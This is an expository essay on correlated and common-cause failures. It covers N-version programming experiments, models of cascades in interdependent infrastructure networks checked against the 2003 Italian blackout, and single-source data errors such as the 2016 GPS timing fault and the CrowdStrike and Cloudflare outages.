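One of the best-known tests of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

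Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed. Programs from the two universities often failed together, so shared teaching at one of them cannot explain the result.

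Some programmers made the same mistakes. More than one, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision, but this shared mistake caused joint failures in only eight cases. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of their code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later developed a model to explain this and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent it. Checking only for identical bugs would therefore miss some of the programs that are likely to fail together.

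Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 1 case in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise. They objected that the problem was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the students had followed no prescribed development method. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams' programs had 82 faults before acceptance, with only one pair of identical faults.

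In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The study with six teams had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their strongest point is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from a more controlled process and also rejected independence.

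Critics also objected that the experiment counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, which a voter could detect. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has still failed. How much detection helps depends on how safely the system can stop. Swedish railways used pairs of programs that turned the signals red whenever they disagreed, which stopped the trains safely, but a controller that has to keep water flowing has no equally safe way to stop.

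Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem, and they allowed that N-version programming might still be useful. The evidence supports both statements, but it does not show how strongly failures would be correlated among large industrial programs written by experienced engineers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. This was a smaller improvement than in 1986, although 68 percent of the possible groups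 of three had no failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification but found no ambiguity behind their own programs' shared faults.

### How many independent systems are ten systems worth?

Correlation also reduces the value of having many systems. For two controllers that each fail with probability *p*, the correlation between their failures is

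*r* = [P(both fail) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

This is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If every pair among *n* systems has the same correlation, the *effective number* of independent systems is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The formula is derived from the day-to-day variance in the proportion of systems that fail. If the failures of one system have variance σ², the proportion of *n* correlated systems that fail has variance σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. For *m* independent systems, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview several people from the same household, because their answers tend to be alike.

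Ten systems with *r* = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent systems. A hundred count as about 3.3, and adding more cannot raise the number above 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3. A regional operator relying on a hundred separately owned pumps to average out one another's failures would therefore get about as much averaging as from three independent pumps.

The effective number is a poor guide to the chance that everything fails at once. In the beta-factor example, *r* is about 0.05, so the ten controllers count as about seven independent ones. The probability that seven independent controllers would all fail on the same day is 10⁻¹⁴, but for these ten it is 0.0005.

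When two groups have the same individual failure rates, the group with the higher correlation can be less likely to fail all together. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, each program fails with probability 0.005 and *r* is about 0.5. Ten such programs all fail on the same input with probability 0.01 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00001. Ten controllers with the same failure probability and β = 0.05 have a correlation of only about 0.05, but they all fail together with probability 0.00025, which is 25 times higher. This is because the rare shared cause stops every controller, while even a hard input makes each program fail only half the time. The comparison supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures.

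### Why the correlation is hard to estimate

Joint failures are rare, so operators have few to count. With the figures used above, two controllers would fail on the same day about once in 27 years if they were independent and about once in four and a half years if β were 0.05. Five years without a joint failure would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 83 percent under independence and 34 percent with the shared cause.

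An operator would need about 6,000 days without an event that stops all ten controllers to be 95 percent confident that such events occur less than once in 2,000 days. That is more than 16 years, during which the operator would probably replace much of the software. Littlewood and colleagues note that even fixing a fault can introduce a new one, so a cautious assessor treats the corrected program as new and starts counting again.

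Testing can be faster than waiting, but it has a similar limit. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor needs about 4,600 realistic trials without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The number rises to 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands would both fail on one demand in a million if their failures were independent, but confirming that directly would take about 4.6 million trials. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

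Pooling records from many sites provides more data. The nuclear industry does this with a database of common-cause failures, but analysts must still decide which components are similar enough to group together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that uncertainties in the method can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. Analysts can also underestimate the danger if the records leave out the conditions that cause joint failures, such as a severe heat wave.

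## Infrastructures that depend on each other: models and outage records

A power station may need a communication network to control it, while the network needs electricity from the station. Researchers have modeled such loops as networks, and the most influential model predicts that two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either could survive alone. Real grids match this prediction less well than the researchers who built the model suggested.

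### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modeled two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. The nodes in A might be power stations, and those in B the communication nodes that control them. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and if either stops working, so does its partner. The links within each network are random and differ between the two.

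To keep working, a node must have a working partner and belong to its network's *giant component*, the one connected cluster that contains a substantial share of all the nodes. The model assumes that smaller clusters stop working once they are cut off from the giant component.

A made-up example with six pairs, each a power station and a control node that depend on each other, shows how failures pass back and forth between two networks. Power lines join stations 1 to 6 in a row. The control nodes have different links: 3–2, 2–1, 1–4, 1–5 and 5–6. If station 3 fails, the row splits in two, and stations 1 and 2 stop because they are in the smaller piece. Control nodes 1, 2 and 3 then lose power. Control node 4 still has power, but its only link was to node 1, so it is cut off and station 4 stops too. Only pairs 5 and 6 survive. Station 4 would have kept running if it had not depended on the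 control network.

### Why the collapse is sudden

The general result concerns very large networks in which each node has *k* links on average. Suppose an accident removes nodes at random and leaves a fraction *p* of them. In a single network, let *S* be the share of all the original nodes that end up in the giant component. A node belongs to it if the node survived the accident and has at least one link to another member. The number of such links varies randomly around an average of *kS*, so the chance of having none is e^(−*kS*). This gives

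*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

With two interdependent networks, a node needs a link to the surviving core in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other. Because the links in the two networks are independent of each other, the second requirement multiplies the probability by the same factor again. If *P* is the share of pairs that survive, then

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

This follows from the equations in the 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues when both networks have the same average number of links.

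The threshold is easier to find after substituting *u* = *kP* and rearranging:

*kp* = *u* / (1 − e^(−*u*))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at *u* = 1.2564. If *kp* is below 2.4554, no core of any size can sustain itself, so everything fails. The threshold is therefore *p* = 2.4554/*k*. At this threshold the surviving share is still 1.2564/*k*, so the core disappears all at once instead of shrinking to nothing.

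For a single network, the same rearrangement gives *kp* = *u*/(1 − e^(−*u*)). The right-hand side falls toward 1 as *u* goes to zero, so the threshold is *p* = 1/*k*. The giant component shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage approaches this threshold.

Solving both equations for *k* = 4 gives these figures:

| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
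|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The exact threshold for the interdependent pair is a loss of 38.6 percent, at which about 31 percent of the pairs still work. Up to that point the damage looks serious but manageable, so an operator extrapolating from the first three rows would not expect the result in the fourth.

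The collapse also takes many steps. If 40 percent of the nodes fail at the start, the giant component contains 53 percent of the original nodes after the first stage of the cascade, 43 percent after the second and 39 percent after the third. The decline then slows, and 30 percent remain after the eighth stage, but the losses soon accelerate and nothing is left by the fifteenth. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same pattern in simulations with 128,000 nodes, where a long plateau precedes a sudden drop. Close to the threshold, some simulated networks stabilized and others broke up completely after the researchers removed the same fraction of nodes from each.

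### Hubs and backup power

Many real networks have a few *hubs*, nodes with far more links than the rest. Hubs make a single network more resistant to random damage, because they hold it together and a random accident will probably miss most of them. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for interdependent networks. Among networks with the same average of four links per node, those with the most uneven distribution of links collapsed earliest. A hub fails when its partner in the other network is cut off, and that partner may have only one or two links and so be easy to cut off. A network with large hubs must also have more nodes with few links to keep the same average.

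Havlin and colleagues describe a version of the model in which only some nodes need a partner, as when communication servers have emergency power supplies. The collapse was still abrupt when 80 percent of the nodes in each network depended on the other, but when only 10 percent did, the network shrank gradually, much as a single network does. For a utility, this means that batteries at enough sites could make failure more gradual as well as less likely. The model doesn't provide a target, since the share needed depends on how the networks are connected, and batteries eventually run out.

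The model is heavily simplified. Its nodes carry no load, and nobody repairs damage or disconnects customers to save the rest of the system. It pairs nodes at random, whereas a real communication site usually draws power from somewhere nearby. A station also stops as soon as it loses its controller. These simplifications make an exact solution possible, but whether they matter in practice depends on how real outages unfold.

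### What happened in Italy

Buldyrev and colleagues began with the blackout that affected almost all of Italy on September 28, 2003. They wrote that the shutdown of power stations directly caused failures in an Internet communication network, which then caused more power stations to break down. A map in their paper uses real locations to show a simulated cascade of this kind, starting from one failed station. To simulate it, the researchers connected each Internet node to the nearest power station and applied their model. In their review, Havlin and colleagues caption the same illustration a "cartoon of a typical cascade".

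The official account, from UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, is different. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the sequence began at 03:01, when a heavily loaded Swiss power line, Mettlen-Lavorgo, discharged to a tree and tripped. Swiss operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because the alternating voltages at the line's two ends were 42 degrees out of step, above the device's limit of 30.

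Much of the load moved to a second Swiss line, Sils-Soazza, which was then carrying about 110 percent of its nominal capacity. It could carry that much for about 15 minutes before it overheated and sagged too far. At 03:11 the Swiss coordinator, ETRANS, telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but this was not enough. At 03:25 the second line also discharged to a tree. Italy's remaining links then tripped within seconds, leaving the country isolated from its neighbours' grids.

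Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity, so the separation left it more than 6,600 MW short. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and customers that together used about 10,900 MW, which would have more than covered the lost imports. But voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during the separation, and power stations were also shutting down. Of 50 large thermal units, 21 tripped before the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, the level at which the others were set to disconnect. Including smaller plants, the additional loss of generation was 7,500 MW. The frequency reached 47.5 hertz two and a half minutes after the separation, and the system collapsed.

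UCTE named four root causes:

1. The operators could not reconnect the first line.
2. They did not recognize how urgent the overload on the second line was, and asked Italy for too little help.
3. Unstable voltages and loss of synchronism prevented Italy from running separately.
4. The line owners may not have cut back trees sufficiently.

The list does not include a failed communication network. UCTE also tabulated the reasons plant owners gave for the loss of 62 large units, such as low frequency, turbine protection and overheated exhaust gas. Loss of communication is not among the main categories. Some of these units failed because other systems around them had failed, but the grid itself connected them. For example, some boilers stopped because their feed pumps ran on grid power.

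An earlier separation supports this explanation. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid also lost its connection to the rest of Europe, leaving it 4,100 MW short. The automatic disconnections worked, the frequency settled at about 48.8 hertz, and the grid survived. According to UCTE, the main difference is that the 1993 separation did not cause the other stability problems seen in 2003.

### Disputes between the inquiries

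The inquiries disagreed about who was to blame. AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), which the Italian energy regulator prepared with its French counterpart, blames the Swiss companies. Under ETRANS's checklist for losing the first line, its operator was to ask Italy to stop the pumps at Italian pumped-storage plants. Those pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and UCTE's investigators thought that stopping them would have made the grid secure again, so they concluded that the grid had complied with the *N-1 rule*, which requires it to withstand the loss of any one element. The two regulators disagreed because Switzerland had not agreed with Italy beforehand that the pumps would be available.

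SFOE, the Swiss federal energy office, said the causes in UCTE's interim report were only the trigger. It said that ETRANS had immediately asked Italy to reduce the excess load and that Italy had responded too slowly. Ten minutes passed before the call, which is hard to reconcile with "immediately". GRTN then took another ten minutes to respond, but it may not have known how urgent the request was. GRTN said that ETRANS had not mentioned the lost line or the overload, while ETRANS said that it had. Neither side gave UCTE a recording of the call.

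Experts also disagreed about whether Italy's automatic disconnections worked properly. UCTE judged that they did, but that there was too little demand to disconnect at night. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) discusses the scheme's "misoperation" and attributes the blackout to its failure to balance generation and demand. In both accounts, the disconnections were insufficient. None of these disputes is about an Internet failure shutting down power stations.

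### Where the two-way story came from

Buldyrev and colleagues cited *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, by Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), for the claim that failures had spread in both directions. Rosato and colleagues simulated how damage to the Italian high-voltage grid would affect GARR, the Internet backbone for Italian research institutions. They found that power failures could have a disproportionate effect on the network even if the two were only moderately coupled. The simulation ran in only one direction, from electricity to the Internet. Buldyrev and colleagues also described their Internet network as a system for supervising and controlling the grid, but GARR is a research backbone, not the system that grid operators use to control substations.

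Rosato and colleagues said that the power grid and the communication network depended on each other during the real blackout. They reported that partial communication failures impaired the grid's control system and interfered with restoring power. UCTE confirms this. From 06:31 to 13:17, the national control center in Rome received no data from the Florence area or the area north of Rome because a telecommunications network had failed. This outage later spread to Naples and Palermo. Staff had to travel to substations and operate equipment there, following instructions by telephone.

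It is hard to tell how much this delayed restoration. UCTE says in one place that the loss of data did not greatly affect the restoration time, but elsewhere attributes a slower pace mainly to problems with remote control. Other obstacles included power stations that could not restart without an outside supply. The first data loss for which UCTE gives a time came three hours after the collapse, so it was an escalating failure and not a cause of the blackout.

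According to the summary published with Buldyrev and colleagues' paper, Sicily escaped the blackout, but UCTE records that Sicily was the last region to get its power back, at 21:40. The blackout is still a good example of communications depending on electricity, but not of the rapid back-and-forth collapse in the model. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but the paper has no other real event to show that infrastructures behave this way.

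### Why a map of the grid can mislead

The failure of the first Swiss line shows a more general problem with the model. It disconnected no one and left the grid a single connected network, so a model based only on connections would have shown almost no damage, even though Italy was cut off from the grid 24 minutes later. The danger came from the power that moved onto other lines, and such a model doesn't include power flows.

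The model can also exaggerate damage. In the model, everything outside the giant component stops working, but part of a real grid can keep running separately if its own power stations match its demand. Most of Italy's grid did so in 1993. Even in 2003, one power plant in the south kept supplying a small island of customers after the rest of the system collapsed.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared this kind of model with one in which overloads spread through a grid. They subjected power networks to random failures and deliberate attacks, then compared three measures of damage. The typical number of links separating two nodes and the loss of connectivity depended only on the pattern of connections. The third measure was the size of the blackout. They concluded that the connection-based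 measures could be misleading. An engineer who used them to decide which substations to protect might choose the wrong ones.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, extended the criticism to coupled networks. They first compared a simple model in which failures spread between neighbors with a model of cascading overloads, and found that the power grid was much more vulnerable than the simple model implied. They then studied power and communication networks together. In the version published in 2017, more coupling usually made the combined system less vulnerable, because communication allowed the grid to respond during a cascade.

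This contradicts Buldyrev and colleagues only if losing communication has the same effect in both models. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), coupling makes the system more robust if a power station can keep running without its control unit, and less robust if it cannot. The assumption in Korkali and colleagues' more favorable case seems closer to how grids ordinarily operate. A station that loses contact with the control room doesn't normally have to shut down, and Italian crews could carry out the first stages of restoration without communication. But this advantage depends on the grid's design, and the grid would become more like the one in the pessimistic model if operators replaced local controls with a remote service that each station needed continuously.

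### How much connection is best

Some networks are connected so that they can share load. A power line between two countries lets each draw on the other's reserves, and neither country's grid necessarily stops working if the line fails. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models such connections. In the model, a node that exceeds its load limit passes load to its neighbors, which may then exceed their own limits.

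A few connections between two networks make large cascades less common in each, because one network can absorb the other's excess load. In simulations, raising the fraction of nodes linked to the other network from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by about 70 percent. Beyond that level the chance rose again, because each network could pass load to the other more easily and the new connections had increased the total load in the system.

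The level of connection that is best for one network may not be best for the others. Brummitt and colleagues found that the largest cascades across the combined system grew as connections added load, and that a network with more capacity sends larger cascades into a smaller neighbor, which could encourage both owners to keep adding capacity. The figure of 0.075 applies to their artificial networks, so a grid operator could not use it as a target. But operators can't assume that adding a connection always makes a network safer or always makes it more dangerous.

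The Italian blackout shows both effects. European countries had linked their grids mainly to help each other in emergencies. UCTE observes that the network was not originally designed for large-scale electricity trading, which had pushed operators closer to its limits. Imports through these links made electricity cheaper in Italy but left a large shortage when the links failed. AEEG disputed that increased trade had caused the separation, since imports that night were normal and matched the forecast. Both can be right if the usual level of trade left operators little time to correct a mistake.

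### Following failures instead of wires

*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) describes an *influence graph*, in which a link from line X to line Y means that Y tends to fail after X. The two lines may be hundreds of kilometers apart, so the graph can represent cascades in which the next line to fail is often not a neighbor of the last one on the grid.

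To build such a model, the researchers divide each cascade into *generations*. The initial failures form generation 0, the failures that follow them form generation 1, and so on. The researchers then estimate how likely each line is to fail in the next generation, based only on which lines failed in the current one. A line that failed three generations ago therefore has no further direct influence.

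Suppose line X fails in 200 simulated cascades. In the next generation, its neighbor, line W, fails in 2 of them, and a distant line, Y, fails in 30. If we ignore other lines that failed at the same time, the graph would give the link from X to W a probability of 0.01 and the link from X to Y 0.15. An engineer looking at a map might reinforce W, but Y would be a better choice, especially if its failure often led to others.

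The total number of failures depends on how many new ones each failure causes. If each causes 0.6 more on average, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …, or 2.5 failures. Reducing 0.6 to 0.5 lowers that total to 2. Improving a few lines whose failures tend to cause many others can therefore reduce the risk of a large blackout more than spreading the same work across the grid.

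Hines, Dobson and Rezaei built their graph from simulated cascades in a test grid with 2,896 branches (lines and transformers). They checked the graph by comparing the sizes of the cascades it produced with those in the original simulation. All the cascades started with two simultaneous failures. This tests how well the graph summarizes the simulation, but any mistake in the simulation would carry over to the graph.

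*A Markovian Influence Graph Formed From Utility Line Outage Data to Mitigate Large Cascades* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) later built its graph from outages that a utility had recorded. Real records avoid simulation errors, but large cascades are rare, so most sequences have few examples. Records also do not show why one line failed after another. In a storm, lightning may strike line X and then line Y a minute later. The graph would count this as influence, even though reinforcing X would not have protected Y. An analyst would need weather data to separate such common-cause failures from cascades.

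### How often failures spread between sectors

Influence graphs usually cover one power grid. Researchers studying failures that spread between power, water, transport and communications have mostly relied on news reports.

Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, analyzed the European incidents in a worldwide database of more than 2,375 serious infrastructure incidents. They found that cascades between sectors did happen, but that a small number of strong dependencies accounted for them. Energy and telecommunications started most of the cascades. Two-way dependence appeared far less often than analysts had assumed in their models. This agrees with CIPedia's remark that mutual dependency seldom occurs, but that glossary draws on work by some of the same researchers, so it is not independent evidence.

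The finding weakens the case for treating every pair of infrastructures as mutually dependent, but news reports probably understate two-way effects. Journalists notice when a blackout stops trains or telephones, but they are less likely to learn that the telephone failure then delayed the repair of the grid. In the Italian case, that information is in the technical account of the restoration, which few news stories would have covered. News reports may also omit small incidents and those that companies don't disclose, and a country with more active media may seem to have more failures.

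In *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies*, McDaniels, Chang and colleagues (2007) studied fewer events in more detail. They used media reports on the 2003 Northeast blackout, the 1998 ice storm in Québec and the 2004 hurricanes in Florida to rate how severe and widespread the effects on other services were. These ratings can help planners decide which services need backup power first. But every event included a major power outage, so the sample cannot show how often failures begin in another sector. In an ice storm or hurricane, the weather may also damage roads and telephone lines directly, so it is difficult to tell how much of the disruption the power outage caused.

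Zimmerman and Restrepo (2006), in *The Next Step*, divided the duration of an outage in another service by the duration of the power outage that caused it. If power is off for 10 hours and the water supply for 30, the ratio is 3. A high ratio means that the other service stays out well after electricity returns, perhaps because staff have to refill pipes or test the water. The ratio measures how badly a power failure affects a service it reaches, but not the probability that it will reach that service.

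Incident counts also give large and small events equal weight. The 2025 Iberian blackout and a burst main that closes one road could each be a single entry in such a database. Two-way failures could therefore be rare and still account for a large share of the total harm, particularly in long outages, when backup batteries run down and repair crews need the services the outage has interrupted.

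## One faulty data source feeding many systems

Users notice when electricity fails, but they may not notice wrong data, because it can still arrive on time and in the right format. An error at the source reaches all the users at once, passes their checks because it looks valid, and leads each one to act correctly on a false input. The ten pump controllers in the invented region accepted the false forecast because 15°C is a valid temperature.

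### Why missing data is easier to catch

If no forecast had arrived, each controller could have detected the problem by itself, because a program can easily check whether an expected file is late. It could then have followed a safe rule, such as filling the tower every night. A wrong forecast is harder to detect because the program needs something to compare it with, such as the weather of the past few days.

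Engineers limit the values a program will accept, but the limits have to allow real extremes. Suppose the temperature reached 34°C today and the controllers reject any forecast more than 15 degrees above or below that. The rule rejects the false forecast of 15°C, but it would also reject a correct forecast of an equally large drop from a strong cold front. It would accept a false forecast of 22°C, which might be enough to keep the pumps idle.

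A backup that uses the same source as the main feed can cause a system to reject correct data. If a controller follows the majority of three feeds and two of them resell one center's forecast, the controller will follow that forecast even when it is wrong and the third feed is right.

### The GPS timing error of January 2016

GPS satellites broadcast the time as well as the data that receivers use to find their position. Telephone networks, power grids and trading firms use this time signal to synchronize distant clocks. Many of them don't otherwise use satellite navigation, so the dependency is easy to overlook.

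The satellites keep their own time scale, which has no leap seconds. To convert it to UTC, the world's civil time, a receiver subtracts the accumulated leap seconds and a tiny correction that the satellites also broadcast:

A₀ + A₁ × (time since the reference date)

GPS receivers calculate UTC from GPS time using a broadcast correction, in which A₀ is the offset on a reference date and A₁ is the rate at which the offset changes. The result is normally accurate to a few nanoseconds. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that at 23:26 UTC on January 25, 2016, a satellite began broadcasting a correction with a reference date of May 11, 2014 and an A₀ of −13.7 microseconds. Receivers that left out A₁ were wrong by 13.7 microseconds. Those that applied the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds, because the A₁ term made up about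 0.7 microseconds over the 625 days since the reference date. Both errors were more than 300 times the published GPS standard of 40 nanoseconds.

The U.S. Air Force's *GPS Ground System Anomaly* (2016) attributes the error to ground software and dates it to the removal of the oldest satellite from the constellation. Operators usually upload new data to each satellite about once a day, so the bad correction took about eight hours to reach 15 satellites, half of those in service. Operators didn't know about the error until users reported trouble. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49 UTC on January 26, three minutes after the fifteenth satellite began broadcasting the error. Operators then stopped the uploads and restored correct data on every satellite by 13:11.

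Navigation continued normally because receivers calculate positions from the satellites' own time scale. But *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly* (2017) estimates that many thousands of clocks were wrong. For a power grid, 13 microseconds is a small error. Alternating current at 60 hertz completes a 360-degree cycle in a sixtieth of a second, so the clocks would have misplaced its phase by about 0.3 degrees. The Swiss line that operators could not reconnect in 2003 had a phase difference of 42 degrees between its ends. *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (2016), from NASPI, a North American group that works on precisely timed grid measurements, lists alarms for lost synchronization but no significant effect on operations. GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet* describes repeated alarms and lost sleep, and expresses relief that the error did not cause a financial sell-off.

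Some receivers rejected the bad correction. Under the GPS specification, a correction is valid for six days, and this one had expired in May 2014. Everywhere on Earth, at least one satellite in view was also broadcasting a correct one. Kovach and colleagues propose that receivers use the correction with the latest reference date, if that date is within the next 72 hours. This rule would have kept a receiver accurate to 2 nanoseconds throughout that week. They acknowledge that it would not catch a correction with a current date and wrong numbers, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

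Many timing receivers contain a local clock that can keep good time for hours if the satellite signal disappears. In January 2016 the signal stayed strong, so a receiver would switch to its own clock only if it had rejected the data. Kovach and colleagues do not report how many receivers did this. Chronos Technology (2016), a timing company, recorded no effect on eLoran, a separate source of time that uses radio transmitters on the ground.

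### A false report from a real news account

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Major US stock indexes fell 1 percent within minutes. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the fall removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500. The Dow Jones index dropped 145 points and regained them four minutes later, according to The TRADE, a trade magazine. Most of the loss was therefore only on paper, but people who sold near the bottom lost real money to the buyers.

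The hoax tweet looked credible to traders because it came from the real account of the Associated Press (AP), a trusted news agency. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the story never appeared on AP's own news wire. A program that waited for the wire to confirm it would not have sold. But waiting loses money when the news is true, because prices move before the confirmation arrives, and this discourages firms from checking.

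It is uncertain how much of the selling was automatic. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, attributes the start of the sell-off to a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", but two weeks after the event regulators still had not identified the firm behind it. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* considers the role of automated trading unclear and also blames human traders. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, Brown infers from his price charts that the selling began about two minutes after the message. That is a long delay for software that can read and trade in a fraction of a second, so people may have contributed more than the popular account suggests.

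Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* points out that the trading algorithms worked as their designers intended. Some of them may not have read the tweet. A program that watches only prices could have sold because prices were already falling, which would make the later part of the drop a cascade.

### Faulty files at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike makes a security program called the Falcon sensor and regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these files made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

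CrowdStrike used a program called a validator to check files before release. According to SecurityWeek, the inputs it checked did not match those the sensor's software received, and CrowdStrike had no test that would have exposed the difference. When the sensor used the file, it tried to read past the end of its data. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer. After restarting, the computer loaded the same file and crashed again.

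A spare server did not help if it ran the same sensor. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, but many computers could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them individually. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

Cloudflare delivers and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). Cloudflare distributes a file listing the characteristics, or *features*, that the model should consider. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem that on November 18, 2025, a change in database permissions caused a database to write multiple entries into the file, doubling its size.

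Cloudflare's network copied the file to all its machines, where it exceeded the software's size limit. A limit like this is useful only if the program can continue after rejecting the file, for example by keeping the previous version. The error message that Willison (2025) quotes shows that the program stopped instead. From outside the network, ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that requests failed when the bot detector tried to evaluate them. The fault therefore blocked websites that had nothing in common except Cloudflare, even though the detector's model had made no bad predictions.

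An older version of the software kept running with the same file but gave every visitor a bot score of 0, according to stas-in-ops (2025), a short summary of the post-mortem. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score indicates a bot, so websites that block low scores may have turned away human visitors. This failure would have been harder to notice than an error page.

Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack. After finding the real cause, they stopped the file from spreading and restored an earlier version, chief executive Matthew Prince writes in a passage quoted in aggregoctt's *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. The failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

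### How the four cases compare

| | How the error entered | How fast it spread | What happened to users | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 2016 | Ground software produced an outdated correction | To 15 satellites in about 8 hours | Clocks kept running with the wrong time | Operators stopped uploads and replaced the data |
| AP, 2013 | Hackers posted from a genuine account | Within minutes | Traders and probably programs sold on false news | AP and the White House denied the report |
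| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A validator passed a faulty file | As fast as computers downloaded it | Computers crashed repeatedly | CrowdStrike withdrew the file and staff repaired the computers |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A database change duplicated entries in a file | Within minutes | Newer software stopped and older software gave wrong scores | Staff restored an earlier file |

In the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare cases, the users' software failed outright. This makes an error obvious, but not necessarily quick to diagnose or repair. When many unrelated websites fail together, for example, an attack is a reasonable first guess. The GPS error was harder for operators to notice, because most equipment kept working and only users with very precise clocks could see that anything was wrong.

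Three of the errors conflicted with information already available: the date on the GPS correction, AP's own wire and Cloudflare's previous file. CrowdStrike's customers had no comparable information, because few could have inspected the file before their computers loaded it. Only CrowdStrike could have protected them, by testing the file on real computers or sending it to a few customers first.

### Weather data that AI models share

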